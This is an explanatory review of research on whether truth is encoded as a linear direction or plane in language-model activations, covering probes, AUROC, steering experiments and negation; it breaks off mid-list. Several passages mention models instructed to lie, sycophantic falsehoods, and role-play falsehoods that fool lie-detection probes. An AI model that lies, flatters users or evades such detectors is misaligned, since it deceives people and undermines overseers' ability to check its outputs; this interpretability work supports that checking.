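# Truth as a direction or a phase in neural network activations

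## How truth is read from a model's activations

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. To do this, it turns the text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which carry information about whether a statement in the text is true. A simple classifier given only these numbers can often separate "The city of Paris is in France" from "The city of Paris is in Japan". Some researchers hope to use this to build lie detectors for language models, but they disagree about what the classifier detects. Each activation is a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. True and false statements might lie at opposite ends of one line in that space, or need a plane to separate them, or lie along directions that change from one part of the model to the next.

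### From a sentence to a vector

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. GPT-3, for example, splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics" (Millière 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*). The model turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that several of these studies use, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

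Every layer contains two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward block transforms each token's vector on its own. Both add their output to the vector instead of replacing it. If h is the vector that enters a layer, a the output of the attention block and f the output of the feed-forward block, the vector that leaves is

h + a + f

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. An activation, or hidden state, is its value at one token and one layer. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, recorded the terms separately and found that their sum matches the activation to within about one part in ten million. After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final token into a probability for every token that could come next.

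Information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) illustrates this with the sentence "The earth is round." The vector at "The" can't contain anything about the earth or its shape, because those words come later. Most researchers use the vector at the end of the sentence because it is the only one that has had access to the whole sentence.

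In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used an experiment to choose which activations to study. They gave a model a prompt ending in the false claim that Chicago is in Canada, and asked it to continue with TRUE or FALSE. Then they ran the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, and copied activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one position and one layer at a time. Most copies had little effect. The ones that pushed the model towards TRUE came from the city name, the end of the statement with its full stop, and the last position, where the model was about to answer. Marks and Tegmark interpreted the activations at the end of the statement as a summary of its truth, and studied those.

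Activations can be read at a statement's last word or at the full stop. Levinstein and Herrmann tried both and saw little difference in accuracy, but the choice affects what the activation contains. "Star" and "planet" have different vectors, so an activation read at the last word mixes the word's identity with anything the model has computed about the sentence. Marks and Tegmark sometimes found that the main axes of variation at the last word grouped statements by their ending, putting all the "China" sentences together whether they were true or false. The full stop is the same token in every sentence, so its identity doesn't add to the differences between activations.

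### Collections of true and false statements

Researchers usually write the true and false sentences by filling in a template, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", correctly for half of them and wrongly for the rest. Marks and Tegmark kept to simple, uncontroversial facts that their models had very probably learned, so that they could attribute a failure to the geometry of the activations rather than to gaps in knowledge. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) covers six topics, from the locations of cities to the classes of animals, and adds negated versions with "not" and compound versions with "and" and "or", for 24 datasets in all. The variety matters because a classifier can learn to rely on any surface feature that happens to accompany truth in its training data.

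A stricter design uses minimal pairs, an idea from linguistics in which two sentences differ in a single respect. Vicidomini's example is "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet," where changing one content word makes the sentence false. Subtracting one activation from the other removes most of what the two sentences share, such as the topic and the template. Vicidomini avoids making the false sentence by adding "not" because negation has its own direction in the activations and the extra word shifts the position of every token after it.

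The labels in such a collection record facts about the world, and the model may lack those facts. Vicidomini had a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, complete 200 prompts from CounterFact, a large public set of factual sentences. It produced the right answer for 64. This is a lower bound on how many of the facts it had, since a model can have a fact and still continue the sentence another way. Even so, its activations may have held little information about truth for many of the pairs.

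### The linear probe

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on activations while leaving the model itself unchanged. Nearly all the work on truth directions uses linear probes, which compute one number per statement:

score = w·h + b

Here h is the activation, w is the truth direction, a vector with as many entries as h, and b is a single number. The dot product w·h multiplies matching entries and adds the results, so w = (2, 1) and h = (3, −1) give 6 − 1 = 5. Geometrically, it measures how far h extends along w, multiplied by the length of w. The number b moves the zero point, and a score above zero counts as "true".

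There are two common ways to find w. The first sets w = μ⁺ − μ⁻, where μ⁺ is the average activation of the true statements and μ⁻ is the average of the false ones, so w points from the false average to the true one. The second, logistic regression, passes the score through σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and treats the result as the probability that the statement is true. It then adjusts w and b until these probabilities fit the labels as well as possible.

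Logistic regression and the difference of means can classify about equally well but give different directions. Marks and Tegmark explain why with a hypothetical model that represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that is not perpendicular to it. If the unrelated feature varies equally among true and false statements, it cancels out in the difference of means, which then recovers the truth direction. Logistic regression instead tilts w away from the truth direction to reduce interference from the unrelated feature, which improves classification. The measured angle between two truth directions therefore depends partly on the fitting method.

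### Scoring a probe

The standard metric is the AUROC (also AUC), the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, counting ties as one half. The table shows six statements from the datasets of Bürger and colleagues, with invented scores.

| Statement | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|
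| The city of Bhopal is in India. | true | 2.1 |
| The moon orbits around the Earth. | true | 0.9 |
| Indium has the symbol As. | false | 0.4 |
| Galileo Galilei lived in Italy. | true | −0.3 |
| The Spanish word 'dos' means 'enemy'. | false | −0.8 |
| The giant anteater is a fish. | false | −1.5 |

Three true and three false statements make nine pairs. Bhopal outscores all three falsehoods, and so does the moon. Galileo outscores two and loses to indium. That is eight wins out of nine, an AUROC of 0.89. With the cut-off at zero the same probe gets only four of the six right, because AUROC looks at the order of the scores and ignores b altogether. Multiply every score by −1 and the AUROC becomes 1/9, or 0.11. A value near 0 therefore means that the probe separates the statements well and has them the wrong way round, while 0.5 means that it has found nothing. (A fitted axis has no built-in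 sign, so somebody has to choose which end to call true.)

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the trained weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones and fitted four kinds of probe to statements about animals. The AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58. With the trained weights, all four reached 1.0, so the probes were not producing the distinction by themselves. Vicidomini used AUROC to test the effect of ending a sentence with a full stop. At layer 0, before the first block, sentences with a full stop give an AUROC of exactly 0.500, as expected. Without the full stop, the average over six models was 0.534, which can only come from the words themselves.

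### Cosines, angles and points in a plane

The length of a vector x is |x| = √(x·x), and the angle θ between two vectors x and y follows from

cos θ = (x·y) / (|x| |y|)

The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite, regardless of their lengths. It gives every dimension the same weight, which can mislead when activations hardly vary along most of them. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) studies activations with 8,192 dimensions, whose variation effectively fills fewer than 100. It uses a version of the cosine that gives less weight to dimensions with little variation.

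Angles also appear when a researcher projects an activation h onto two perpendicular directions of length 1, v₁ and v₂. The projections x = v₁·h and y = v₂·h give a point (x, y) in a plane. Its distance from the origin is r = √(x² + y²), and its angle, measured from the positive x-axis, runs from −180 to 180 degrees. For example, the point (3, 4) has r = 5 and an angle of about 53 degrees, while (−3, 4) has the same r and an angle of about 127 degrees. One can also write the point as the complex number x + iy, with v₁ as the real axis and v₂ as the imaginary axis, which changes the notation but adds no information.

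The point (−3, 0) has an angle of 180 degrees simply because its x-coordinate is negative. The angle also depends on where the origin lies. Subtracting 2 from the x-coordinate of (1, 1), for example, changes its angle from 45 to 135 degrees. Researchers normally subtract an average activation before projecting the data, so the choice of average affects every angle in the plane.

### Three things that "angle" can mean

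The word turns up all over this literature for measurements that have little to do with one another.

The *position of a statement in a fixed plane* is the angle of the point (x, y). It is defined for a single statement at a single layer, and the claim that truth is a phase is about this angle.

A researcher can measure the angle between two truth directions by fitting w twice, on different layers, prompts or kinds of sentence, and taking the cosine. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) fit one direction while a model answers honestly and another while it follows an instruction to lie, then compare the two at each layer. Each direction is computed from averages over many statements, so the angle is not a property of any single statement.

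In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, Marín (2026) appends a correct or an incorrect word to the same query and measures, at each layer, how far each word moves the activation from that of the query alone. The two displacements stay about equally long on average, but the cosine between them falls from 1.00 at the start to between 0.65 and 0.80 in the middle layers, an angle of roughly 37 to 49 degrees. The calculation doesn't use a truth direction. Marín warns that the model may just be adjusting to whatever word is appended, and that only a control with random words could show whether it is.

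It is easy to mistake evidence about one of these angles for evidence about another. Suppose that at layer 10 all statements lie along a line, with true ones at one end and false ones at the other, and that at layer 20 they lie the same way along a line perpendicular to the first. The fitted truth direction has turned by 90 degrees. But within each layer, every statement still sits at 0 or 180 degrees relative to that layer's line, and the sign of its projection onto the line completely separates true from false. So a truth direction can rotate through the whole model without truth being a phase anywhere in it.

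### True statements, correct answers and beliefs

Marks and Tegmark use "truth" to mean factuality, which is whether a statement the model reads is true or false. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, distinguish this from a parallel line of work on whether the model's own output is correct. The two can differ when the model lies. For example, a model instructed to answer falsely says "False" when asked whether a true statement is true, so the input is true but the output is wrong. A probe that predicts one kind of label well may predict the other badly.

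What a model "believes" is a separate question, and researchers disagree about whether the word applies at all. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose that an internal representation should count as belief-like only if it is accurate, coherent, uniform across domains and actually used by the model. High accuracy on labelled facts meets only the first of these conditions. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in AI systems, relies instead on behaviour, checking whether a model's answers stay consistent across related questions.

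In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested whether eight lie-detection probes would flag falsehoods told in role-play or rate them as true, as the character would. They had three models answer as characters whose views contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 responses. Many of the probes failed, particularly when the right and wrong answers came from the same character.

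### Five views of the geometry

The simplest view is that one direction separates true from false statements across topics and sentence forms, which Marks and Tegmark support for sufficiently large models. Bürger and colleagues add a second direction, along which true and false statements switch sides when the sentence contains "not". Vicidomini proposed treating the first two fitted directions as the axes of a complex plane and reading truth from the angle, but has since withdrawn this phase interpretation. Yang and colleagues, and in a different way Poulis and colleagues, hold that the truth direction itself changes, so it may differ from one layer or instruction to the next. Ying and colleagues hold that many truth directions coexist, some of which work for nearly every kind of truth and others for only one.

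## The view that truth is a single direction

The simplest proposal about the geometry of truth is that it is a single direction, and this proposal also has the most direct evidence. Marks and Tegmark released the founding study in 2023 and published it at a conference in 2024. Earlier probes could already separate true from false statements, but some of them failed on sentences containing "not", probably because they had learned something that only correlated with truth in their training data. Marks and Tegmark therefore looked for a direction that would separate true from false across very different kinds of statements.

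### Ruling out shortcuts

They studied LLaMA-2, an older family of open models from Meta, in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Their main datasets contain 1,496 statements about where cities are, 354 about what Spanish words mean, and 3,960 comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". Other datasets negate these statements or join two of them with "and" or "or". They also used three existing collections of harder material. The largest, CounterFact, has 31,960 statements.

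Marks and Tegmark constructed their datasets to remove some clues that a probe could exploit. If they had chosen the countries in false city statements at random, a sentence ending in "China" would have been true more often than false, because China has so many large cities. They instead drew the false countries with the same frequencies as the true ones. When they joined two statements with "and", they made each half true with probability 1/√2 (about 0.71), independently of the other, so that the whole was true half the time.

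Probability is harder to separate from truth, because a language model probably represents how likely a text is, and true sentences are often likely ones. Truth correlates at 0.85 with the log probability that the 70B model gives to the sentence across the city statements, and at 0.95 across the Spanish ones. For negated statements the correlations reverse, to −0.63 and −0.89, because the model still gives France the highest probability after "The city of Paris is not in". As a further check, Marks and Tegmark trained a probe on likelihood alone, using 10,000 texts that state no particular fact and end in either the most likely token or the hundredth most likely.

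### Truth without labels

Principal component analysis uses no labels and finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of points varies most. In the 13B and 70B models, the first two of these directions were enough to separate true from false statements in the template datasets. A probe with thousands of weights can pick up a faint difference, but this method only shows differences that account for much of the variation. The templates help here because they hold nearly everything except truth constant. More surprisingly, the main direction for city statements also separated true from false statements in other datasets, including CounterFact.

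The results depended on model size. In the 7B model, statements comparing two numbers clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true statements separated from false ones, but the direction for "larger than" statements was opposite to the direction for "smaller than" statements. In the 70B model, both kinds separated along a common direction. Marks and Tegmark concluded that larger models represent more abstract features, and that the direction in a smaller model may represent something narrower than truth, such as a close association between two words.

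### Mass-mean probing

Marks and Tegmark call their own fitting method mass-mean probing. It starts from the difference of means, here written θ, and uses it in two ways:

p(x) = σ(θᵀx) for new kinds of statement

p(x) = σ(θᵀΣ⁻¹x) for statements like those in the training data

Here x is an activation with the average subtracted, and the covariance matrix Σ measures how activations vary around the average of their own class. The inverse of Σ corrects for unrelated features that overlap with the truth direction.

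A made-up example with two coordinates shows how. Suppose true statements exceed false ones by an average of 1 in the first coordinate and 0 in the second, so θ = (1, 0). The first coordinate also has its own random variation, with variance 1, and an unrelated feature with variance 1 adds equally to both coordinates. The rows of Σ are then (2, 1) and (1, 1), and the best classifier points along Σ⁻¹θ = (1, −1), which is 45 degrees away from θ even though truth lies along θ alone. The second coordinate contains no information about truth by itself, but subtracting it removes the unrelated feature from the first. If the variation is normally distributed, this raises the AUROC from 0.69 to 0.76.

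Marks and Tegmark prove that when both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, logistic regression also converges to the direction Σ⁻¹θ with enough data. Mass-mean probing keeps θ as the candidate truth direction and uses Σ⁻¹θ only to draw the boundary between the classes.

### Transfer between topics

If a model has one truth direction, a probe trained on one topic should work on others. In the 13B and 70B models, probes often did. For example, probes trained only on number comparisons, both "larger than" and "smaller than", classified more than 95% of the Spanish statements correctly. This held for logistic regression, mass-mean probing and contrast-consistent search, which finds a direction without labels by requiring opposite answers for a statement and its negation.

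Training on statements together with their opposites improved transfer. A feature that correlates with truth in one half of such data and with falsehood in the other doesn't help the probe overall, so the fitted direction depends on it less. The probes trained on likely and unlikely text did well on the Spanish statements but fell below chance on datasets where the true sentences are the unlikely ones, so likelihood alone can't explain the transfer.

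### Changing the model's answer

Marks and Tegmark then tested whether the direction affects what the model does. They gave the model two Spanish statements, each labelled TRUE or FALSE, and a third for it to label. As the model processed the third statement, they added or subtracted the probe's direction in the activations at the end of that statement. They scaled the direction so that adding it to the average activations for false statements would give the same probe score as the average activations for true ones.

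Let g be the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) in the model's answers, with g₊ for true statements, g₋ for false ones, and g* for false ones after the addition. The effect is

(g* − g₋) / (g₊ − g₋)

An effect of 0 means the answers did not change, and an effect of 1 means the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones. The same measure, with true and false swapped, applies to making true statements look false.

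| Probe trained on | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Mass-mean | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Larger and smaller | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
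| Larger and smaller | Mass-mean | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

These numbers are the best evidence that the model uses the direction. A vector computed from sentences about cities changes the model's outputs for statements about Spanish vocabulary, in the best case by the full difference between true and false statements. In the 13B model, the mass-mean direction changes these outputs far more than the logistic regression direction does, although the two classify the Spanish statements about equally well. This would be expected if logistic regression finds a direction tilted away from the one the model uses.

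In the last row, however, the mass-mean direction for likelihood moved the 13B model by 0.70 one way and 0.54 the other, even though it comes from texts whose labels have nothing to do with truth. All the interventions used the Spanish statements, where truth and probability correlate at 0.95, so making a sentence look likelier should have a similar effect to making it look truer. Marks and Tegmark suggest this correlation as a possible reason, and list the strength of the result among their open questions. Repeating the interventions on negated statements, where the correlation reverses, would separate the effects of truth and likelihood much better.

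### How later work narrowed the claim

Marks and Tegmark limited their conclusion to one model family and to simple, uncontroversial statements, for which truth can't be distinguished from being widely believed. A direction fitted to affirmative statements can also fail on negated ones, which later led Bürger and colleagues to add a second axis.

Poulis and colleagues tested probes on statements of varying difficulty. The harder ones require counting ("Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names) or arithmetic with up to three operations. For simple facts, probes became almost perfect in the early to middle layers. For arithmetic and real counting, they succeeded only in much later layers, and the fitted directions stabilized less from layer to layer. Poulis and colleagues conclude that truth directions are reliable mainly when the model can retrieve the answer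 without working it out.

*How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that adding text before a statement changes the direction or length of its truth vector, and that relevant text generally changes it more. Ying and colleagues find that sycophantic falsehoods, told to please the user, separate from other falsehoods after a model's post-training. *From Directions to Cones* (Yu, Bulusu and colleagues, 2025) identifies cones of directions that influence truth-related behaviour. A cone contains all the positive combinations of several vectors.

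The evidence still supports a narrower claim, that in a large enough model, at a suitable layer, one direction separates simple true statements from simple false ones across many topics. The method is also still in use. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) uses only fifty labelled examples to compute its direction as an average displacement, and applies it with one dot product.

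### Why training might create a truth direction

Language models aren't trained to label statements as true or false, so why would they form a truth direction? In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that they do so because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false statements near other false ones. For example, a page that describes the moon landing as a hoax is more likely than most to continue with a claim that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can therefore better predict the second.

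The evidence comes from 71,274 labelled mentions of events in 2,913 news articles. About 2.1% of the mentions are labelled "certainly false", and two mentions from the same article are both labelled false about twice as often as expected by chance. This is weak support, because labels of this kind record whether the text presents an event as having happened. An accurate article about two cancelled concerts would have both concerts labelled "false", even though everything it said was true.

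The incentive itself is easier to establish. Ravfogel and colleagues built an artificial language in which every text has the form x, y, x′, y′. Here x and x′ are subjects, such as countries, and y and y′ are attributes, such as capitals. With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. If there are many possible attributes, a model that works out which case it is in saves

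H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits when it predicts y′. The saving is a full bit when half the texts are true, and about 0.08 bits when 99% are.

They then analysed a model with a single attention layer, which gives equal weight to every token so far and passes the tokens' vectors through one matrix, W. Each word has an input vector e, for when the model reads it, and an output vector u, which makes the model predict it. All these vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. With the coefficients set to 1 for simplicity, the mechanism works like this:

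1. The model memorises that France goes with Paris. Reading "France" adds the output vector for Paris and subtracts the input vector for France: W e(France) = u(Paris) − e(France).
2. It also learns the reverse association: W e(Paris) = e(France) − u(Paris).
3. Attention combines the two. For "France, Paris" they cancel completely. For "France, Rome" the sum is u(Paris) − e(France) + e(Italy) − u(Rome), where nothing cancels.
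4. The activation at the second word consists of that word's own vector, a vector for its position in the text, and half of the sum from step 3. Its length is √2 after a true pair and √3 after a false one.
5. Layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales each vector to a fixed length, divides by this number. The position vector is the same in every text, but its share of the result is now 1/√2 = 0.71 for true pairs and 1/√3 = 0.58 for false ones. A linear probe along the position vector, with a cut-off of about 0.64, separates them perfectly.

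Without step 5, no linear probe could work. Before normalisation, the activation is the sum of a part that depends on the country and a part that depends on the city. The activations for "France, Paris" and "Italy, Rome" therefore add up to the same total as those for "France, Rome" and "Italy, Paris". A linear probe's scores for the two true pairs must then have the same sum as its scores for the two false pairs, so it can't put both true pairs above the cut-off and both false pairs below it.

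The difference in length helps the model predict the next attribute. After a true pair, normalisation divides the scores of the candidate answers by a smaller number, which widens the gaps between them and makes the prediction more confident. After a false pair, no candidate has a clearly higher score than the rest. For example, Paris and Berlin tie in the text "France, Rome, Germany".

Ravfogel and colleagues also trained every component of one-layer models, using 512 subjects and 99% true texts. The models memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches of training examples. For thousands more batches, they kept predicting the memorised attribute with near certainty even when the first pair was false. A linear truth code appeared abruptly at around 7,500 batches, and the models' confidence after false pairs fell at roughly the same time. Small transformers trained on sentences from CounterFact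 went through these stages in the same order.

The evidence from large models is mixed. When Ravfogel and colleagues placed two false sentences before a factual prompt, Llama-3-8B gave the correct answer about 4.5 times less probability than when the two sentences were true. Pushing its activations towards the average for true statements tended to raise that probability again. They also tested saved copies of Pythia-6.9B, an open model, from throughout its training. The share of test facts it had memorised rose from 1% at step 1,000 to 66% at step 20,000 and 88% at the end, while a truth probe's AUROC rose from 0.47 to 0.75 and then 0.83. Memorisation and AUROC rose together much more than in the small models, and they found no sign that layer normalisation separates true from false statements in Pythia. They present their mechanism as one of several possible ways that this separation could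 arise.

The account is limited in two ways. First, "true" in the artificial language means the attribute that usually accompanies a subject in the training texts, so the direction measures agreement with what the model memorised. Second, each model trained on this language learned a single kind of fact, as did each model trained on CounterFact. The mechanism therefore explains why a linear truth code might form for capitals, but not yet why the same direction should also work for Spanish vocabulary.

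### An axis from unlabelled pairs

Vicidomini, whose phase interpretation did not survive, now defends the single direction with a different way of finding it. The method starts from minimal pairs. For each pair i, let dᵢ be the activation of the true sentence minus that of the false one, and stack these differences as the rows of a matrix D. A singular value decomposition (SVD) factors D into

D = U S Vᵀ

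and the first column of V, called v₁, is the truth axis. Of all vectors of length 1, it is the one for which the squared projections (dᵢ·v)² have the largest total. Computing it involves no training, and reading a new activation takes one dot product.

The method doesn't need to know which sentence in each pair is true. The axis v₁ depends only on

DᵀD = d₁d₁ᵀ + d₂d₂ᵀ + … + dₙdₙᵀ

Swapping the two sentences of a pair turns dᵢ into −dᵢ, which doesn't change DᵀD because (−dᵢ)(−dᵢ)ᵀ = dᵢdᵢᵀ. For example, two pairs with differences (3, 1) and (3, −1) give a DᵀD with rows (18, 0) and (0, 2), so the axis is (1, 0). Swapping the sentences of the second pair changes its difference to (−3, 1). DᵀD stays the same, but the difference of means changes from (3, 0) to (0, 1), a perpendicular direction.

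The method still needs some supervision, because somebody has to write pairs in which exactly one sentence is true and choose which sign of the axis stands for true. It also assumes that truth is the strongest pattern in the differences. If the pairs differed more in some other consistent way, v₁ would capture that difference instead.

Vicidomini compared the axis with a probe trained on all 1,536 coordinates in Qwen2.5-1.5B. On held-out pairs, the axis and the probe reached AUROCs of 0.938 and 0.989 for a set of 45 hand-picked pairs of common facts, 0.792 and 0.854 for 250 pairs from CounterFact, and 0.638 and 0.841 for a mixture of different kinds of material. The signal also passed a test with shuffled labels. Giving a classifier readings from every layer instead of only the best one changed the AUROC by between −0.015 and +0.019.

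### Is truth one-dimensional for facts the model knows?

The gap between the axis and the probe grows from 0.051 on the common facts to 0.062 on CounterFact and 0.203 on the mixture. Vicidomini's explanation is that a single axis can detect truth for facts the model has learned, because truth is nearly one-dimensional there, while other facts need a full probe because their signal is weak and spread over many directions. If so, the axis could classify a statement by the side on which it falls, and also indicate how much the model has learned about a subject by how well a set of statements on that subject separates.

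The three datasets don't establish this. The first two gaps differ by 0.011, and Vicidomini puts the sampling error of one AUROC at about 0.022 for 250 pairs. The third gap is large, but when different kinds of facts are mixed, the kind with the largest and most consistent differences can largely determine the axis. In another mixture, of eight kinds of facts, the shared axis was almost identical to the one for statements about continents, with a cosine of 0.99.

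A gap is also poor evidence of extra dimensions. Any linear probe projects activations onto one vector, however many coordinates it uses. In the two-coordinate example above, truth has one dimension by construction, yet the tilted classifier still beats the truth direction by 0.07, about the same gap as on CounterFact.

Vicidomini extended the comparison to 14 models, using 250 CounterFact pairs for each. The table also shows each model's know-rate as the number of recall-test prompts it answered correctly out of 200.

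| Model | Right answers out of 200 | Single axis | Full probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 55 | 0.705 | 0.762 | 0.057 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 64 | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 76 | 0.831 | 0.882 | 0.051 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 63 | 0.790 | 0.848 | 0.058 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 79 | 0.844 | 0.883 | 0.039 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 72 | 0.690 | 0.831 | 0.141 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 85 | 0.785 | 0.903 | 0.118 |
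| Gemma-2-2B | 71 | 0.777 | 0.875 | 0.098 |
| Gemma-2-2B-it | 69 | 0.876 | 0.883 | 0.007 |
| Granite-1B | 52 | 0.662 | 0.806 | 0.144 |
| Granite-3B | 68 | 0.682 | 0.832 | 0.150 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 62 | 0.748 | 0.831 | 0.083 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 66 | 0.616 | 0.644 | 0.028 |
| Phi-2 | 75 | 0.694 | 0.759 | 0.065 |

If the explanation were right, models with higher know-rates should have smaller gaps. Over all 14 models the correlation is about −0.07, which is practically nothing. Vicidomini argues that know-rates are not comparable between families, and makes the claim only within each family. (An earlier version said that the gap follows knowledge every time. Vicidomini withdrew this after finding that one row came from the wrong dataset.)

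Even the weaker claim fits only some of the models in the table. The gap shrinks from the smaller Llama-3.2 model to the larger one, and the two Qwen models with the highest know-rates have the smallest gaps in their family. In the Granite family, the gap grows slightly as the know-rate rises. The two Gemma models have almost the same know-rate, 71 and 69 out of 200, but gaps of 0.098 and 0.007. One of them has been further trained to follow instructions, so something other than factual knowledge must explain the difference in their gaps. OLMo-2-1B has a small gap only because neither the axis nor the probe separates its activations well.

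A better test would divide facts into those a single model can reproduce and those it can't, then measure the gap in each group. It should also use larger models. Vicidomini tested no model above about 3 billion parameters, but among LLaMA-2 models, Marks and Tegmark found a shared direction for opposite comparisons only at 70 billion.

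## The view that truth needs a second axis for negation

A probe trained only on affirmative statements can fail on statements containing "not". Levinstein and Herrmann showed this in 2023 (journal version 2025) by rebuilding an earlier lie detector on LLaMA 30B, an open model with 60 layers. They trained its probes, which were small neural networks rather than linear probes, on statements about topics such as animals, cities and companies, and tested them on scientific facts. They then negated some of these facts, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and tested the probes again.

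| Layer | Facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, with some negations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81% | 37% | 60% |
| 56 | 82% | 37% | 57% |
| 60 | 83% | 41% | 53% |

The probes scored 37% to 41% on negated statements, so they labeled many of them incorrectly. Guessing would have scored about 50%, because about half the statements were true. Levinstein and Herrmann suggest that a probe might detect "true and contains no negation" instead of truth. But such a probe would label every negated statement false and also score about 50%, so this wouldn't explain the lower scores.

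Contrast-consistent search, which uses no labels, failed in a different way. For a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻, it trains a probe p to minimise

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero when either probability is 0. A probe that detects the word "not" can make both terms zero by giving every affirmative statement 1 and every negated statement 0. In the last layer, Levinstein and Herrmann's probes gave affirmative statements an average of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035, and were 55% accurate. Normalising the two groups separately was meant to hide the "not", but it didn't prevent this.

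### Two directions instead of one

Bürger and colleagues explain the failure on negated statements with two directions. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true in affirmative and negated statements alike. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, points from false to true in affirmative statements, but from true to false in negated ones. They approximate each activation a as

a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

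Here μ is the average activation for the statement's dataset, which contains either affirmative or negated statements on one topic. The label τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and the polarity p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. There are four cases:

| Statement | τ | p | τp | a − μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | 1 | 1 | 1 | t_G + t_P |
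| Paris is in Japan. | −1 | 1 | −1 | −t_G − t_P |
| Paris is not in Japan. | 1 | −1 | −1 | t_G − t_P |
| Paris is not in France. | −1 | −1 | 1 | −t_G + t_P |

The product τp is 1 for both sentences about France and −1 for both sentences about Japan, so t_P represents whether the sentence would be true without the "not". A model could get this from a simple association between Paris and France. Despite its name, t_P doesn't represent whether a sentence contains "not", which p alone indicates.

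The truth direction for affirmative statements is t_A = t_G + t_P, and the one for negated statements is t_N = t_G − t_P. A probe trained only on affirmative statements finds something close to t_A, and so includes t_P. Adding and subtracting the two equations gives

t_G = (t_A + t_N)/2

t_P = (t_A − t_N)/2

Bürger and colleagues fit t_G and t_P by least squares, minimizing the total squared distance between the real activations and the approximation. When the data contain equal numbers of all four cases, t_G is the average of τ(a − μ) and t_P is the average of τp(a − μ).

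How much t_P contributes depends on the balance of affirmative and negated statements in the training data. If m is the average polarity of the data, and half the statements of each polarity are true, the average of τ(a − μ) is t_G + m t_P. With equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, m is 0 and the t_P term disappears. Levinstein and Herrmann added 550 negated statements to roughly 16,000 affirmative ones in their training data, so m was about 0.93. Their probes weren't linear, so the formula doesn't apply exactly, but the imbalance probably explains much of why the added negations helped so little.

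### Does the same plane work for every topic?

Any two vectors t_A and t_N lie in a plane, so such a plane always exists for a single topic. The claim is interesting only if the same plane also works for other topics. Bürger and colleagues tested this in LLaMA3-8B by fitting t_G and t_P on five topics and classifying statements on the sixth. Accuracy along t_G was high for both affirmative and negated statements, while accuracy along t_P was high for affirmative statements and close to zero for negated ones.

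To look for further dimensions, they averaged the true and the false activations separately in each dataset and applied principal component analysis to the averages. With affirmative and negated statements together, the first two components explained a little over 60% of the variance. The first had a cosine of 0.87 with t_G, and the second had a cosine of 0.93 with t_P. Adding statements with "and" and "or" produced no large third component.

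This leaves nearly 40% of the truth-related variance outside the plane. Part of it is specific to single topics. After Bürger and colleagues removed t_G and t_P from the activations, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities. A probe trained on the remaining activations for affirmative and negated statements didn't transfer, but one also trained on "and" statements transferred to other "and" and "or" statements. So the plane leaves out some general information about truth, although what it leaves out adds little to accuracy.

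One could describe the same plane with t_A and t_N, but Bürger and colleagues prefer t_G and t_P because true and false comparisons, such as "Fifty-one is smaller than sixty-two", separate along t_G but not along t_P. The model seems to represent these comparisons as neither affirmative nor negated. They found the same two-dimensional structure in LLaMA2-13B and Gemma-7B, and added Mistral-7B in the final version of the paper.

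### A lie detector based on the general direction

Bürger and colleagues built a classifier called TTPD, short for Training of Truth and Polarity Direction. It has four steps:

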